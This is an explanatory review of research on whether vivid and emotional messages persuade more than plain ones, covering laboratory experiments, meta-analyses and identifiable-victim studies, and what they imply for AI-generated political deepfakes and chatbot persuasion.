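# Does vivid emotional content persuade, and what does that mean for AI persuasion risk?

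## What vividness means and how persuasion is measured

In persuasion research, a vivid message is one with more concrete detail, imagery and feeling than a plain version containing the same information. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied vividness for decades, partly because people who write messages for a living expect it to persuade. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1984) describes this as a common belief among marketing practitioners. The belief matters more now that generative AI can produce text, images, sound and video on request. If vivid messages change minds more than plain ones do, cheap tools for making moving stories and realistic footage should give propagandists and fraudsters more power over what people believe and how they vote.

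Some researchers who monitor elections make this claim directly. In *Synthetic Influence*, written for the Budapest research institute Political Capital, Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) argued that realistic deepfakes (AI-made video, images or audio of things that never happened) can be particularly persuasive, that they stir fear, anger and moral outrage, and that they go on shaping attitudes after people learn they are false. It appeared in April 2026, during a Hungarian election campaign in which the governing party, Fidesz, used such videos heavily. After Fidesz lost, Krekó, Demény and colleagues repeated the claim in *Hungary's 2026 Election*, but judged the AI content "only partially successful" in swaying opinion. The defeat is weak evidence either way, since nobody knows how Fidesz would have done without the videos. In their survey, 37% of Hungarians who had come across such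 videos said that one had misled them at some point, but this doesn't show whether the videos changed how they voted.

By late October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, had identified 220 US political advertisements made at least partly with AI, according to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026). It put their cost at more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One showed the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in an invented scene, playing a board game with incendiary slogans on the cards. Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, quotes the epistemologist Cailin O'Connor, who thinks that bad feelings about a public figure can persist even in voters who recognise the advertisement as synthetic. Researchers at New York University's Center on Tech Policy think such advertisements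 are more likely to mobilise voters and raise money than to change which candidate people choose.

Similar warnings have been wrong before. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on generative AI and elections, collects early predictions, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". But the fakes American voters saw in 2024 had limited impact, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Extra fingers and single camera angles made those fakes easier to spot, so we can't conclude from 2024 that better video would also have limited impact.

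### The definition

Most experiments use a definition that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross gave in 1980. By their definition, information is more vivid the more it engages people's emotions, the more concrete and easy to picture it is, and the more "proximate" it is. Information is proximate when people can see or hear it for themselves, or when it concerns something that happened recently or nearby.

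The contrast between vivid and plain wording is easiest to see in financial news. Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011) point out in *Who Believes the Hype?* that a company can "exceed" analysts' expectations or "shatter" them, and that its growth can be "strong" or "explosive". In their experiments, everybody assigned to a given market received the same financial statements and forecasts, while the vividness of the news flashes varied. Keeping the statements and forecasts the same matters because vivid wording often carries extra information. An investor could reasonably take "explosive" growth to be faster than "strong" growth, and would then be responding to that information as well as to the style.

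Vividness overlaps with emotional appeal, narrative, medium and the identification of victims, but it differs from each of them. The definition of vividness includes emotion, but an emotional appeal, a message meant to persuade by arousing a feeling, can be abstract, like a slogan about national betrayal. A narrative has characters and a sequence of events, but it can be as dry as a police report. A paragraph of text can be more vivid than a video of an economist reading out a table, so medium doesn't determine vividness. A message can also identify a victim by name and age without adding any imagery.

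Researchers studying vividness have often changed several features of a message at once. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, list what experimenters have varied under that label: pictures or no pictures, concrete or abstract words, stories or statistics, and direct or indirect transmission of the information. If a study compares an AI-generated video of a weeping refugee telling her story with a paragraph of asylum statistics, the two differ in medium, narrative, emotion and identification, and any of these could explain a difference in the result.

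### How vividness might help or hurt

The simplest reason to expect vivid messages to have an advantage is that people are more likely to look at them on a crowded screen. Laboratory studies mostly remove this advantage because participants know they are supposed to read the message. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

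Attention does not always help the persuader, though. *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (Smith and Shaffer, 2000) draws on theories in which people who think harder about a message become more sensitive to the quality of its arguments, which makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive.

People may also remember a vivid message for longer. Blondé and Girandola connect this with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever comes readily to mind. Someone who can easily recall a burning house may overestimate the risk of fire. If this is how vividness persuades, its advantage might appear only after a delay, once memory of the plain version has faded. Concrete detail also helps people picture an outcome, and picturing it tends to make a message about it more persuasive. Sympathy doesn't depend on memory or a judgment of risk, because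 one person's suffering may make an audience want to help whatever they conclude about the scale of the problem.

Stories might also reduce counter-arguing, since a reader absorbed in a plot may spend less effort on objections. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that absorption explains most of a story's persuasive effect. The researchers built a system that helps people write a story about their own life in a possible future, with an AI model suggesting the next few words. They tested it in two experiments, which covered cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. Most of the attitude change that they could trace through a feeling came through the sense that the issue was close to the writer's own life, and almost none came through absorption alone. The researchers did not assign either feeling at random, so the analysis cannot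 establish cause.

Vividness may backfire by distracting people. Smith and Shaffer wrote three versions of a warning about alcohol. In the plain version, they wrote that drinking slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. They described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents" in one vivid version and reactions slowed "to a snail's pace" in the other. A snail is easy to picture but has nothing to do with danger, so the image may distract people from the argument. They found the same fault in an earlier experiment, whose message urged airlines not to publicise terrorist threats and called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". Picturing a foaming martyr probably makes people want to hear about the threat, which undermines the argument. A revolting image may also make people stop thinking about the message altogether.

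People also distrust AI-generated content. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that a Texas candidate who had an AI-generated double of his opponent recite the opponent's remarks would probably have done better to present the quotations on their own. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* likewise warns campaigns that these ads might backfire. In the Hungarian survey, 90% of respondents found AI-generated or manipulated videos in politics unacceptable, and Krekó and colleagues cite this as one reason the videos had limited success. Still, O'Connor's point about lingering feelings suggests that a person can disapprove of an advertisement and be moved by it.

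### Five outcomes

"Persuasion" can refer to quite different changes in a person. Take an invented case, a generated video in which a nurse turns patients away from a closing hospital. Researchers could look for any of these:

- Belief that an event happened: the viewer thinks that a camera recorded this scene.
- Belief about facts: the viewer raises their estimate of how many hospitals are closing.
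- Attitude to a policy: the viewer becomes more favourable to public money for hospitals.
- Action: the viewer signs a petition, gives money or votes for a party that promises the funding.
- Sharing: the viewer forwards the video.

One of these outcomes can change without the others. People forward videos they know are fake, as jokes or as warnings, and a viewer who realizes the nurse is fake may still come away wanting more money for hospitals. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) measures recognition and sharing intentions separately. It uses 42 short videos, half AI-generated and half human-made on matching topics, and links people's overconfidence in telling the two apart to their intentions to share. These intentions are self-reported, so they don't show whether people would actually share the videos.

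Most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes or beliefs rather than behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they generally measure how far people agree with a statement before and after seeing AI-generated content. Agreement is easy to measure, but it may be a poor predictor of what people do. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested emotionally vivid, personalised letters about climate change and found that they increased readers' empathy, but found no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour.

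*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) quantifies the gap between attitude and action using the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. How much people said they had learned from an AI conversation correlated strongly with attitude change (r = 0.85) but hardly at all with behaviour change (r = −0.16). A correlation alone does not show that one thing causes the other.

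### Two comparisons

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to get no message, a plain message or a vivid version of the same message, then ask them about hospital funding. Support is 50% in the no-message group, 53% in the plain group and 54% in the vivid group. The persuasive effect of the vivid message is the difference between the vivid and no-message groups, which is 4 percentage points (pp). Its vividness advantage is the difference between the vivid and plain groups, which is 1 pp.

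| Group | Support | Difference from no message | Difference from plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50% | – | – |
| Plain version | 53% | 3 pp | – |
| Vivid version | 54% | 4 pp | 1 pp |

The 4-point figure is useful to a campaign deciding whether to send anything, and the 1-point figure to one that has already written a leaflet and is deciding whether to pay for a video. Citing the 4 points as proof that emotional video is powerful would credit vividness with 3 points that came from the information alone. The same caution applies to real results. Simon reports a study of more than 42,000 people in the United Kingdom in which conversations with AI models moved political attitudes by around 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group. That is a sizeable effect, but on its own it doesn't show what vividness contributed.

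### Reading the estimates

Because studies use different scales, researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is 5 points.

Ashkinaze and colleagues, who report effects in standard deviations (SD), compared personalised stories with two alternatives. Some participants read an expert-written story on the same issue, and others used the writing system for an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. On satellite security, the personalised stories raised policy support by 0.54 SD compared with the expert story and 0.67 SD compared with unrelated writing. On science funding, the figures were only 0.16 and 0.10, even though the stories had made both issues feel closer by nearly the same amount. The science figures also imply that the expert story did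 no better than unrelated writing. A message can therefore persuade more than another message and still have very little effect. Neither comparison isolates the effect of vividness, since no group read a plain version.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with a chatbot that argued against participants' views moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, with an interval from 0.305 to 0.412, clearly above zero. For covert persuasion over eight weeks, the estimated change in votes on the proposal was 1 pp, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That interval includes both zero and effects large enough to decide a close vote.

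Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterward and present it as what they set out to test. Ashkinaze and colleagues preregistered both experiments. Publication bias is the tendency of journals and authors to publish clear positive findings more readily than null ones. It distorts a meta-analysis, a statistical average over many studies, because weak or null results are more likely to be missing. Blondé and Girandola searched for unpublished work to limit this problem, but they had to drop 30 of the 57 eligible articles because they could not get the full text or necessary data. They also left out non-significant results reported without averages and standard deviations, so their estimate of the vividness advantage may be too high.

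## Laboratory comparisons of vivid and plain messages

*Judgmental Biases Resulting from Differing Availabilities of Arguments* (Reyes, Thompson and Bower, 1980) describes a well-known experiment in favour of vividness, a mock trial. Students played jurors in the case of Sanders, who had run a stop sign on his way home from a party and hit a garbage truck. Nobody had tested his blood for alcohol, so the case against him was circumstantial. The prosecution said he had staggered against a serving table as he left the party and knocked a bowl to the floor. In the vivid version, the bowl was full of guacamole, which splattered over a white shag carpet. The defence pointed out that the truck was grey and hard to see at night. In the vivid version, the truck's owner explained that grey hides the dirt, and asked whether he was supposed to paint his trucks pink.

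The vivid and plain versions carried much the same evidence, since details like the colour of the carpet have no bearing on whether Sanders was drunk. Some jurors read a vivid prosecution and a plain defence, and others read the reverse. When they judged the case straight after reading it, vividness made no reliable difference. When they judged it again two days later, they leaned toward whichever side had presented its case vividly.

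The researchers explained the delay through the availability heuristic. Jurors could recall most of the arguments just after reading, but two days later the guacamole came to mind more easily than a plain bowl. If that is right, a study that measures attitudes only minutes after the message could miss an advantage that appears later.

However, later evidence on the memory explanation is mixed. Blondé and Girandola describe a 1986 experiment by Shedler and Manis in which vivid material improved recall of the arguments and shifted judgments, but statistical analysis showed no link between the two effects. People may remember a vivid detail and be swayed by the message without the memory causing the persuasion. Some retellings also omit a qualification to the original finding. *Beyond the obvious*, for example, cites the mock trial among studies showing that vivid information has a disproportionate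 influence on judgment, without mentioning the jurors' first verdicts.

### Expected and actual persuasion

Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed the laboratory evidence in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". They attributed much of the confusion to the many loose ways researchers had made messages vivid. They also suspected that laboratory studies could miss the effect because they remove the competition for attention that a vivid message might win.

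Other researchers suggested that the vivid messages in these studies were not vivid enough. Smith and Shaffer point out that many of the reviewed studies used questionable comparisons, such as a recording with a printed text, and that most vividness studies never asked participants whether they found the vivid message vivid. They add that this explanation has a limit, because a weak version of something that works should produce a small benefit or none, yet several experiments found that vivid messages persuaded less than plain ones.

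In *The Vividness Effect*, Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson (1988) examined why so many people believe in the effect when it is so hard to find. In two experiments, participants judged vivid messages to be more persuasive, but those messages changed attitudes no more than plain ones did. The attitude result is weak evidence by itself. Blondé and Girandola included one comparison from this work, with 33 participants, and calculated a vividness advantage of −0.11 SD (95% confidence interval about −0.8 to 0.6), so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction. The more useful finding is that people's ratings of a message's power did not match its measured effect on attitudes.

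This gap could let a false intuition persist indefinitely. Vivid messages are interesting and easy to remember, and people can easily mistake either quality for persuasiveness. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because somebody who has watched a moving film about a hospital closure can't know what they would have thought after reading a plain leaflet instead. An advertiser who runs only the vivid version has no comparison either. Asking a focus group which version is more persuasive won't help, since the group will probably share the intuition. People can make the same mistake about AI-generated video when they predict its effect from how powerful a clip seems to them.

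### When vividness helps and when it hurts

By the mid-1980s, researchers had found positive, null and negative effects of vividness, and they began to look for the conditions that produce each. Kisielius and Sternthal proposed that a vivid message makes people think more about its subject, and that its effect depends on how favourable those thoughts are. The thoughts needn't come from the message. A picture of a car on a mountain road might remind one reader of a holiday and another of a breakdown. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), Kisielius and Sternthal named this the availability-valence hypothesis and used it to explain why so many experiments find no effect. If a picture brings good and bad associations to mind equally, they may cancel out.

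In three experiments from their 1984 paper, Kisielius and Sternthal compared words with pictures. Blondé and Girandola calculated effects of −0.28, −0.46 and 0.16 SD, where positive values favour the vivid message, from samples of 90, 58 and 58 participants. None differs reliably from zero, though an average over a whole experiment may hide the opposite effects that the hypothesis predicts in different groups. The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Unless researchers measure beforehand what a picture brings to mind, they can explain any result afterward by supposing that the thoughts were favourable or unfavourable.

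Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested Taylor and Thompson's suggestion about attention. They recorded vivid and plain messages on two issues, one of them whether airlines should publicise terrorist threats. They told some participants to listen carefully and let others attend to whatever they liked, so that the message seemed incidental. The second group remembered the vivid message less well and found it less persuasive than the plain one, although Frey and Eagly had expected vividness to help in that group. A second experiment gave the same result. Blondé and Girandola put the disadvantage at 0.46 SD, with 171 participants. The disadvantage disappeared among participants told to pay attention.

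Frey and Eagly concluded that colourful language and metaphors had made it harder for people to take in the argument. Their result counts against the idea that vivid messages would be more persuasive if experimenters stopped making people concentrate. It is less informative about social media feeds, where vivid posts compete with hundreds of others and most people never look at the plain ones.

Smith and Shaffer thought that the particular images caused the problem, such as the "foaming martyrs" that made terrorist threats seem worth knowing about. In their first experiment, 45 students read health warnings about smoking, drinking and overeating and then, after a three-minute break, listed the arguments they could recall. Those whose version contained images that fitted the warning, such as bloody accidents, recalled 6.46 arguments on average. Those who read the snail version, whose images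 did not fit the warning, recalled 4.18, almost the same as the 4.17 in the plain group.

The second experiment measured the attitudes of 288 students. Smith and Shaffer again used the airline message, in plain, fitting and ill-fitting versions. The fitting version described the person phoning in a threat as "a zit-faced Bozo", which suggests a prank the public can safely ignore. The ill-fitting version kept the description of foaming martyrs. Each version had either strong arguments or weak ones, such as the worry that panicking passengers might vomit on the airport carpet. Participants rated the policy from 1 to 9, with higher scores meaning more agreement with the message.

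| Version | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, fitting images | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |
| Vivid, ill-fitting images | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |

The last column shows how much readers distinguished good arguments from bad ones. They distinguished them much more when the images fitted the message than when they didn't, although participants rated the two versions as equally vivid. Smith and Shaffer report that, across all participants, neither vivid version differed significantly from the plain one on this measure. The differences were clearer among people who scored low on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard. This pattern is plausible, since people who scrutinise every message don't need an image to prompt them, but the test for a difference between low and high scorers narrowly missed statistical significance.

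The ill-fitting images lowered agreement by about half a point compared with the plain version when the arguments were strong, but raised it by 0.41 when the arguments were weak. These differences were not tested separately, but they suggest that a distracting image weakens a strong case and may help a propagandist whose case would not hold up if people thought about it carefully.

In *Figural Vividness and Persuasion*, Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin (2011) drew a related distinction between figural vividness, where the central argument itself is vivid, and ground vividness, where the imagery decorates the material around it. They proposed that figural vividness helps persuasion and ground vividness distracts from the argument. Blondé and Girandola took an estimate of 0.24 SD in favour of vividness from this work, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, which includes zero.

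Fit therefore has some support from experiments designed to test it. But when Blondé and Girandola compared results across studies, they found that whether the vivid elements matched the argument made no significant difference to the size of the effect on attitudes or intentions. Their coding may have been too imprecise to detect a difference, because they worked from published descriptions, which don't show what images people actually formed. Smith and Shaffer had to try their health messages on 23 pilot participants to learn that. Still, the claim that vivid messages work when the images fit rests on a handful of experiments with American students.

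### The average vividness advantage

The best available average comes from Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis of 43 experiments from 27 articles, published or carried out between 1976 and 2015. Vivid messages had a larger effect than plain ones, by 0.31 SD on attitudes (95% CI 0.18 to 0.43) and 0.39 SD on intentions (95% CI 0.23 to 0.56). On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, the attitude difference is about 8 points. That is considerably more than Taylor and Thompson's review would suggest.

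The reported total sample of 7,575 is the sum of the 4,468 people in the attitude analysis and the 3,107 in the intention analysis. Since 17 experiments measured both outcomes, this total counts many people twice. The sample sizes listed for the individual experiments add up to about 5,200. Most participants were students, and most of the experiments took place in the United States. The analysis covered only attitudes and intentions, not behaviour.

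The average also depends on a few extreme results. In one experiment with 118 internet users, a personal story beat statistics by 2.22 SD. In another, with 40 students, animated graphics had an advantage of 1.82 SD. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the advantage fell to 0.17 SD for attitudes and 0.22 SD for intentions. When they instead dropped the experiments with fewer than 35 people per group, the figures were 0.22 and 0.32. Every figure remained clearly above zero, and they describe their findings as unchanged by these checks. But the attitude estimate without outliers is little more than half the original, or about 4 points on the same 100-point scale.

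Their rule for studies with more than two levels of vividness may also have raised the estimate. They report an advantage of 0.30 SD for Smith and Shaffer, which matches the difference between the plain message and the version with fitting images. The version with ill-fitting images, averaged over weak and strong arguments, did no better than the plain one. Only three studies had more than two levels, so the rule probably had little effect on the overall average.

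Publication bias is harder to judge. When small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, the remaining small studies show larger effects than the big ones do. Blondé and Girandola saw this pattern when they plotted their results, but Egger's test, a statistical check for it, gave p-values of 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. They concluded that bias was unlikely, but with so few studies, results this close to the threshold are better treated as a reason for caution.

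Their other analyses looked for conditions that make the advantage larger or smaller:

- Memory: studies in which people recalled more of the message found larger effects, but only eight attitude studies reported recall. Since a long message gives people more to recall than a short one, the raw counts are hard to compare.
- Thoughts: effects on attitudes were larger where people listed more positive thoughts about the message, as Kisielius and Sternthal would predict. This result comes from six studies.
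- Topic: the advantage for attitudes was 0.41 SD larger on positive topics than on negative ones.
- Type of vividness: for intentions, testimonials produced larger effects than other methods, while concrete wording produced smaller ones.

Warnings about AI propaganda usually concern fear, anger and outrage, and the result on topics appears to show that vividness is weakest for that kind of content. However, every experiment that Blondé and Girandola coded as having a positive topic was about advertising a product or service, while the negative ones were mostly about health risks. People may have less at stake when they evaluate an unfamiliar brand, which would make their attitudes easier to change. Political attitudes hardly feature in either group.

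### What to expect from the next vivid message

A persuader choosing between two versions of a message needs to know both the average effect and how much results vary, since they can vary widely even when the average is positive. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) collected meta-analyses of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, such as whether to use humour, ask rhetorical questions or mention opposing arguments. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. For each choice, they calculated the average correlation between the version people received and how far it persuaded them. The median of the 30 averages was about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

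Their figure for vividness, 0.15, was higher than most, but it came from Blondé and Girandola's data on attitudes, so it isn't independent confirmation. They added a prediction interval, which shows where the effect in a single new study is likely to fall. When effects differ between studies, this interval is much wider than the confidence interval for the average effect. For vividness, the confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.21, and the prediction interval from −0.168 to 0.440. Converted to standard deviations, the prediction interval means that the next vivid message could plausibly do anything from about 0.3 SD worse than its plain version to almost 1 SD better.

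The negative values mean that some vivid messages persuade less than plain ones, although most persuade more. They do not cast doubt on the positive average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, an interval this wide implies that the vivid version would persuade less about one time in six. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that 28 of their 30 prediction intervals included both positive and negative values. Specifying conditions, such as the type of audience or topic, hardly narrowed the intervals, although half of the message design choices had too few studies to try this.

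| Choice | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence or less | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| Vivid or plain | 0.150 | −0.168 to 0.440 |
| Text with visuals or text alone | 0.056 | −0.240 to 0.342 |
| Intense or mild language | 0.018 | −0.195 to 0.230 |

Adding more evidence had a larger average effect than making the message vivid, and it was one of only two choices whose interval was entirely above zero. These estimates come from different experiments on different topics, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that a persuader with limited time would do at least as well by finding another good piece of evidence as by making the existing evidence more vivid. Adding pictures and using stronger language, two things people often mean by vividness, had very little effect on average.

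These figures all compare one version of a message with another, so O'Keefe and Hoeken warn against reading a small correlation as evidence that persuasion fails. They also note that small differences can matter in a close election or when a message reaches a very large audience.

O'Keefe and Hoeken's analysis helps explain why researchers disagreed about vividness for so long. An experiment needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. The median study in their collection had 161, which gives about a 25% chance. Most experiments also use a single example of each kind of message, which O'Keefe and Hoeken compare to testing a theory about men and women by studying one man and one woman. We may learn something about one vivid message from such an experiment, but not much about vividness in general.

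Because the interval is wide, a campaign that writes only one vivid advertisement has reason for modest expectations. A campaign that can cheaply produce fifty versions, test them and keep the most persuasive one might do considerably better than the average. Testing would help only to the extent that the variation in results comes from the messages themselves rather than from differences in experimental method.

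### Emotional and factual appeals

Much of the concern about AI persuasion is about emotion more than concrete detail, and emotional appeals have a separate literature. Ng, See and Cheung combined 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 participants, in *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*. They defined an affective appeal as one that works on feelings, for example through smiling faces or words like "optimism!", and a cognitive appeal as one that works on beliefs, through facts, a list of benefits or a scientific diagram. They left out stories and metaphors, which work on both feelings and beliefs.

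Affective appeals had a small advantage over factual ones of 0.105 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.034 to 0.176. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, that is less than 3 points. The prediction interval ran from −0.655 to 0.865, so the factual appeal could easily do much better in a new study. These figures don't isolate the effect of vividness, because the two kinds of appeal usually differ in content as well as style. For example, a smiling face and a list of health benefits give people different reasons to buy the same yoghurt.

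Ng and colleagues found that the result varied with culture, using an index that scores countries by how much people see themselves as independent individuals or as members of a group. In more collectivist countries, affective appeals had an advantage of 0.193 SD. In more individualist ones, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, the estimate was −0.033, practically no difference. Countries differ in many ways besides individualism, so the cause could be something else. But there is little support for assuming that emotional messages beat factual ones in the countries where most of this research took place.

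Their tests found no sign of publication bias, and unpublished dissertations gave much the same results as journal articles, although they caution that such tests perform poorly when effects are small and varied. They take the overall result to mean that ordinary people are fairly accurate in believing that emotional appeals work better. This is a more favorable view of people's intuitions than Collins and colleagues reached, but the two are compatible, because people may be right about which kind of message works better on average and still badly overestimate the difference.

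## The identifiable victim experiments and their replications

The meta-analyses of vivid messages covered attitudes and intentions, but researchers who study charity appeals can count the money people give. Their best-known finding is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to one specific, known person than to unnamed or statistical victims. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that a particular person's death stirs anxiety, guilt and awe, but "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death".

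*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) gives the example of Jessica McClure, a child trapped in a well in Texas, whose family received more than $700,000. That money might have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care. But her case can't show why people donated, because they knew her name and story and may have responded to those details rather than to the fact that she was one particular person.

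Small and Loewenstein therefore looked for a way to identify a victim without revealing anything about them. In their laboratory experiment, students received $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost the money by drawing a card. Those who kept theirs could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterward. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others.

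They repeated the idea with 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh, who earned $5 for a survey and then read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four needy families. In one version, the charity had already chosen which family would get the house but didn't reveal its choice. In the other, it had yet to choose. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

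Neither experiment varied vividness, since the versions contained the same details. If the results are right, part of a moving story's apparent power may come from knowing that a specific person needs help, which a plain sentence could convey equally well.

### The appeal about Rokia

The experiments that made the effect famous used a much richer message. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 in one-dollar bills for a survey about technology, then handed each person an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. In one version of the letter, people saw a picture of a little girl and read that the money would go to Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other version gave statistics, such as three million children short of food in Malawi and 11 million Ethiopians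 in immediate need of food aid.

In the first experiment, with 121 people, half also read a short lesson before the letter. It explained that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, and gave Jessica McClure as an example. In the second experiment, changing the wording of the lesson made no difference. In the third, with 159 people, one group read about Rokia and the statistics together. In the fourth, 165 people first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt when they heard the word "baby".

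| Experiment and what people read or did before deciding | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| First: letter only | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| First: lesson about the effect, then the letter | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Third: letter only | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Third: Rokia and the statistics together | $1.43 | – |
| Fourth: questions about feelings | $2.34 | about $1.50 |
| Fourth: arithmetic | $1.19 | about $1.50 |

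People who received the lesson gave half as much to Rokia as people who didn't, and no more in response to the statistics. Their giving was more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. Adding the statistics to Rokia's letter similarly reduced donations, even though it gave donors more information about the need.

Small and colleagues explain this through sympathy. A single child arouses it immediately, and careful thought can weaken it. Statistics arouse little sympathy to begin with, so thought has little to weaken. A simpler explanation for the third experiment's results is that millions of hungry people make a $5 gift seem pointless. The arithmetic questions in the fourth experiment were meant to rule this out, since they had nothing to do with hunger. But everyone in that experiment answered either arithmetic questions or questions about feelings, so its results alone can't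 show whether the first lowered donations to Rokia or the second raised them. People in the third experiment gave $2.38 without answering either set, which suggests that arithmetic lowered donations.

The evidence for sympathy itself is weaker. In the first experiment, people rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and those who had read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who had read the statistics. Their ratings correlated more strongly with their donations (r = 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but with about 30 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

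Deliberation does not always make people less generous. Small and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided whether to subsidise drugs for people with AIDS, some of whom seemed responsible for their infection. Liberals who were mentally busy with another task gave less to the patients they blamed, while those who had time to think treated all the patients alike.

The letters also differed in more than whether they identified a victim. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that only Rokia's letter included a picture or explained how the money would help. Her letter told a story about a child, while the statistical letter listed separate facts about adults as well as children. The $1.66 gap in the first experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences.

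### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, separated some of these features. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight sick children who would die unless somebody raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. They varied how much the students learned about the children, then asked the students how many shekels they would hypothetically contribute.

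| Information about the children | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Details raised the offers for a single child but not for a group. Students who saw the pictures offered almost twice as much for one child as for all eight. Kogut and Ritov suggest that people see an individual as a coherent whole and respond with more feeling. In a second experiment, students reported the most distress after reading about a single identified child. In a third, 78 students could donate real money, and they gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight.

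The pattern fits the explanation, but the numbers are noisy because each group had about 30 students, whose offers varied widely. Learning a child's age appears to have reduced the average offer from 47 shekels to 26, a difference that was not statistically significant and that nobody had predicted. The real-money experiment included only identified children, so it supports the claim about one victim versus many, but not the claim that identifying a victim increases donations.

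### The average effect

Lee and Feeley's (2016) meta-analysis, which Hart and colleagues cite, combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05, or about 0.1 SD. This is a third of the correlation O'Keefe and Hoeken reported for vividness. An experiment would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, but the first Rokia experiment had 121. If the true effect is this small, a significant difference found in such a small experiment is almost certainly exaggerated.

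Lee and Feeley found the effect most reliable when an appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a single child who lived in poverty and bore little responsibility for it. Rokia's letter closely matches that description. This pattern may mean that the effect needs those conditions. It may also mean that researchers who imitated a famous study were more likely to publish when they got the same result.

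Maier, Wong and Feldman tested the second possibility by reanalysing the same experiments with a method that allows for publication bias. They found moderate evidence of bias, and the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. They estimated the average correlation at 0.002, with an interval from 0 to 0.004. The interval is narrow partly because the method averages over several models, including some that fix the effect at exactly zero, and it describes the average effect rather than the effect of every possible appeal. But the largest experiments also show almost no effect, even without correction. One, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

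A separate meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, *Helping one or helping many?*, found that people help less as the number of victims grows. This supports the pattern that Kogut and Ritov found for groups, but doesn't show that a name or a face increases giving.

### The failed replications

Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the Rokia study, using hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as the only one so far and as failed. The effect of identifying the victim had a partial eta squared (ηp²) of .000 (95% confidence interval .000 to .003), compared with .06 in the first Rokia experiment. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in donations that a factor explains once the other factors in the experiment are set aside.

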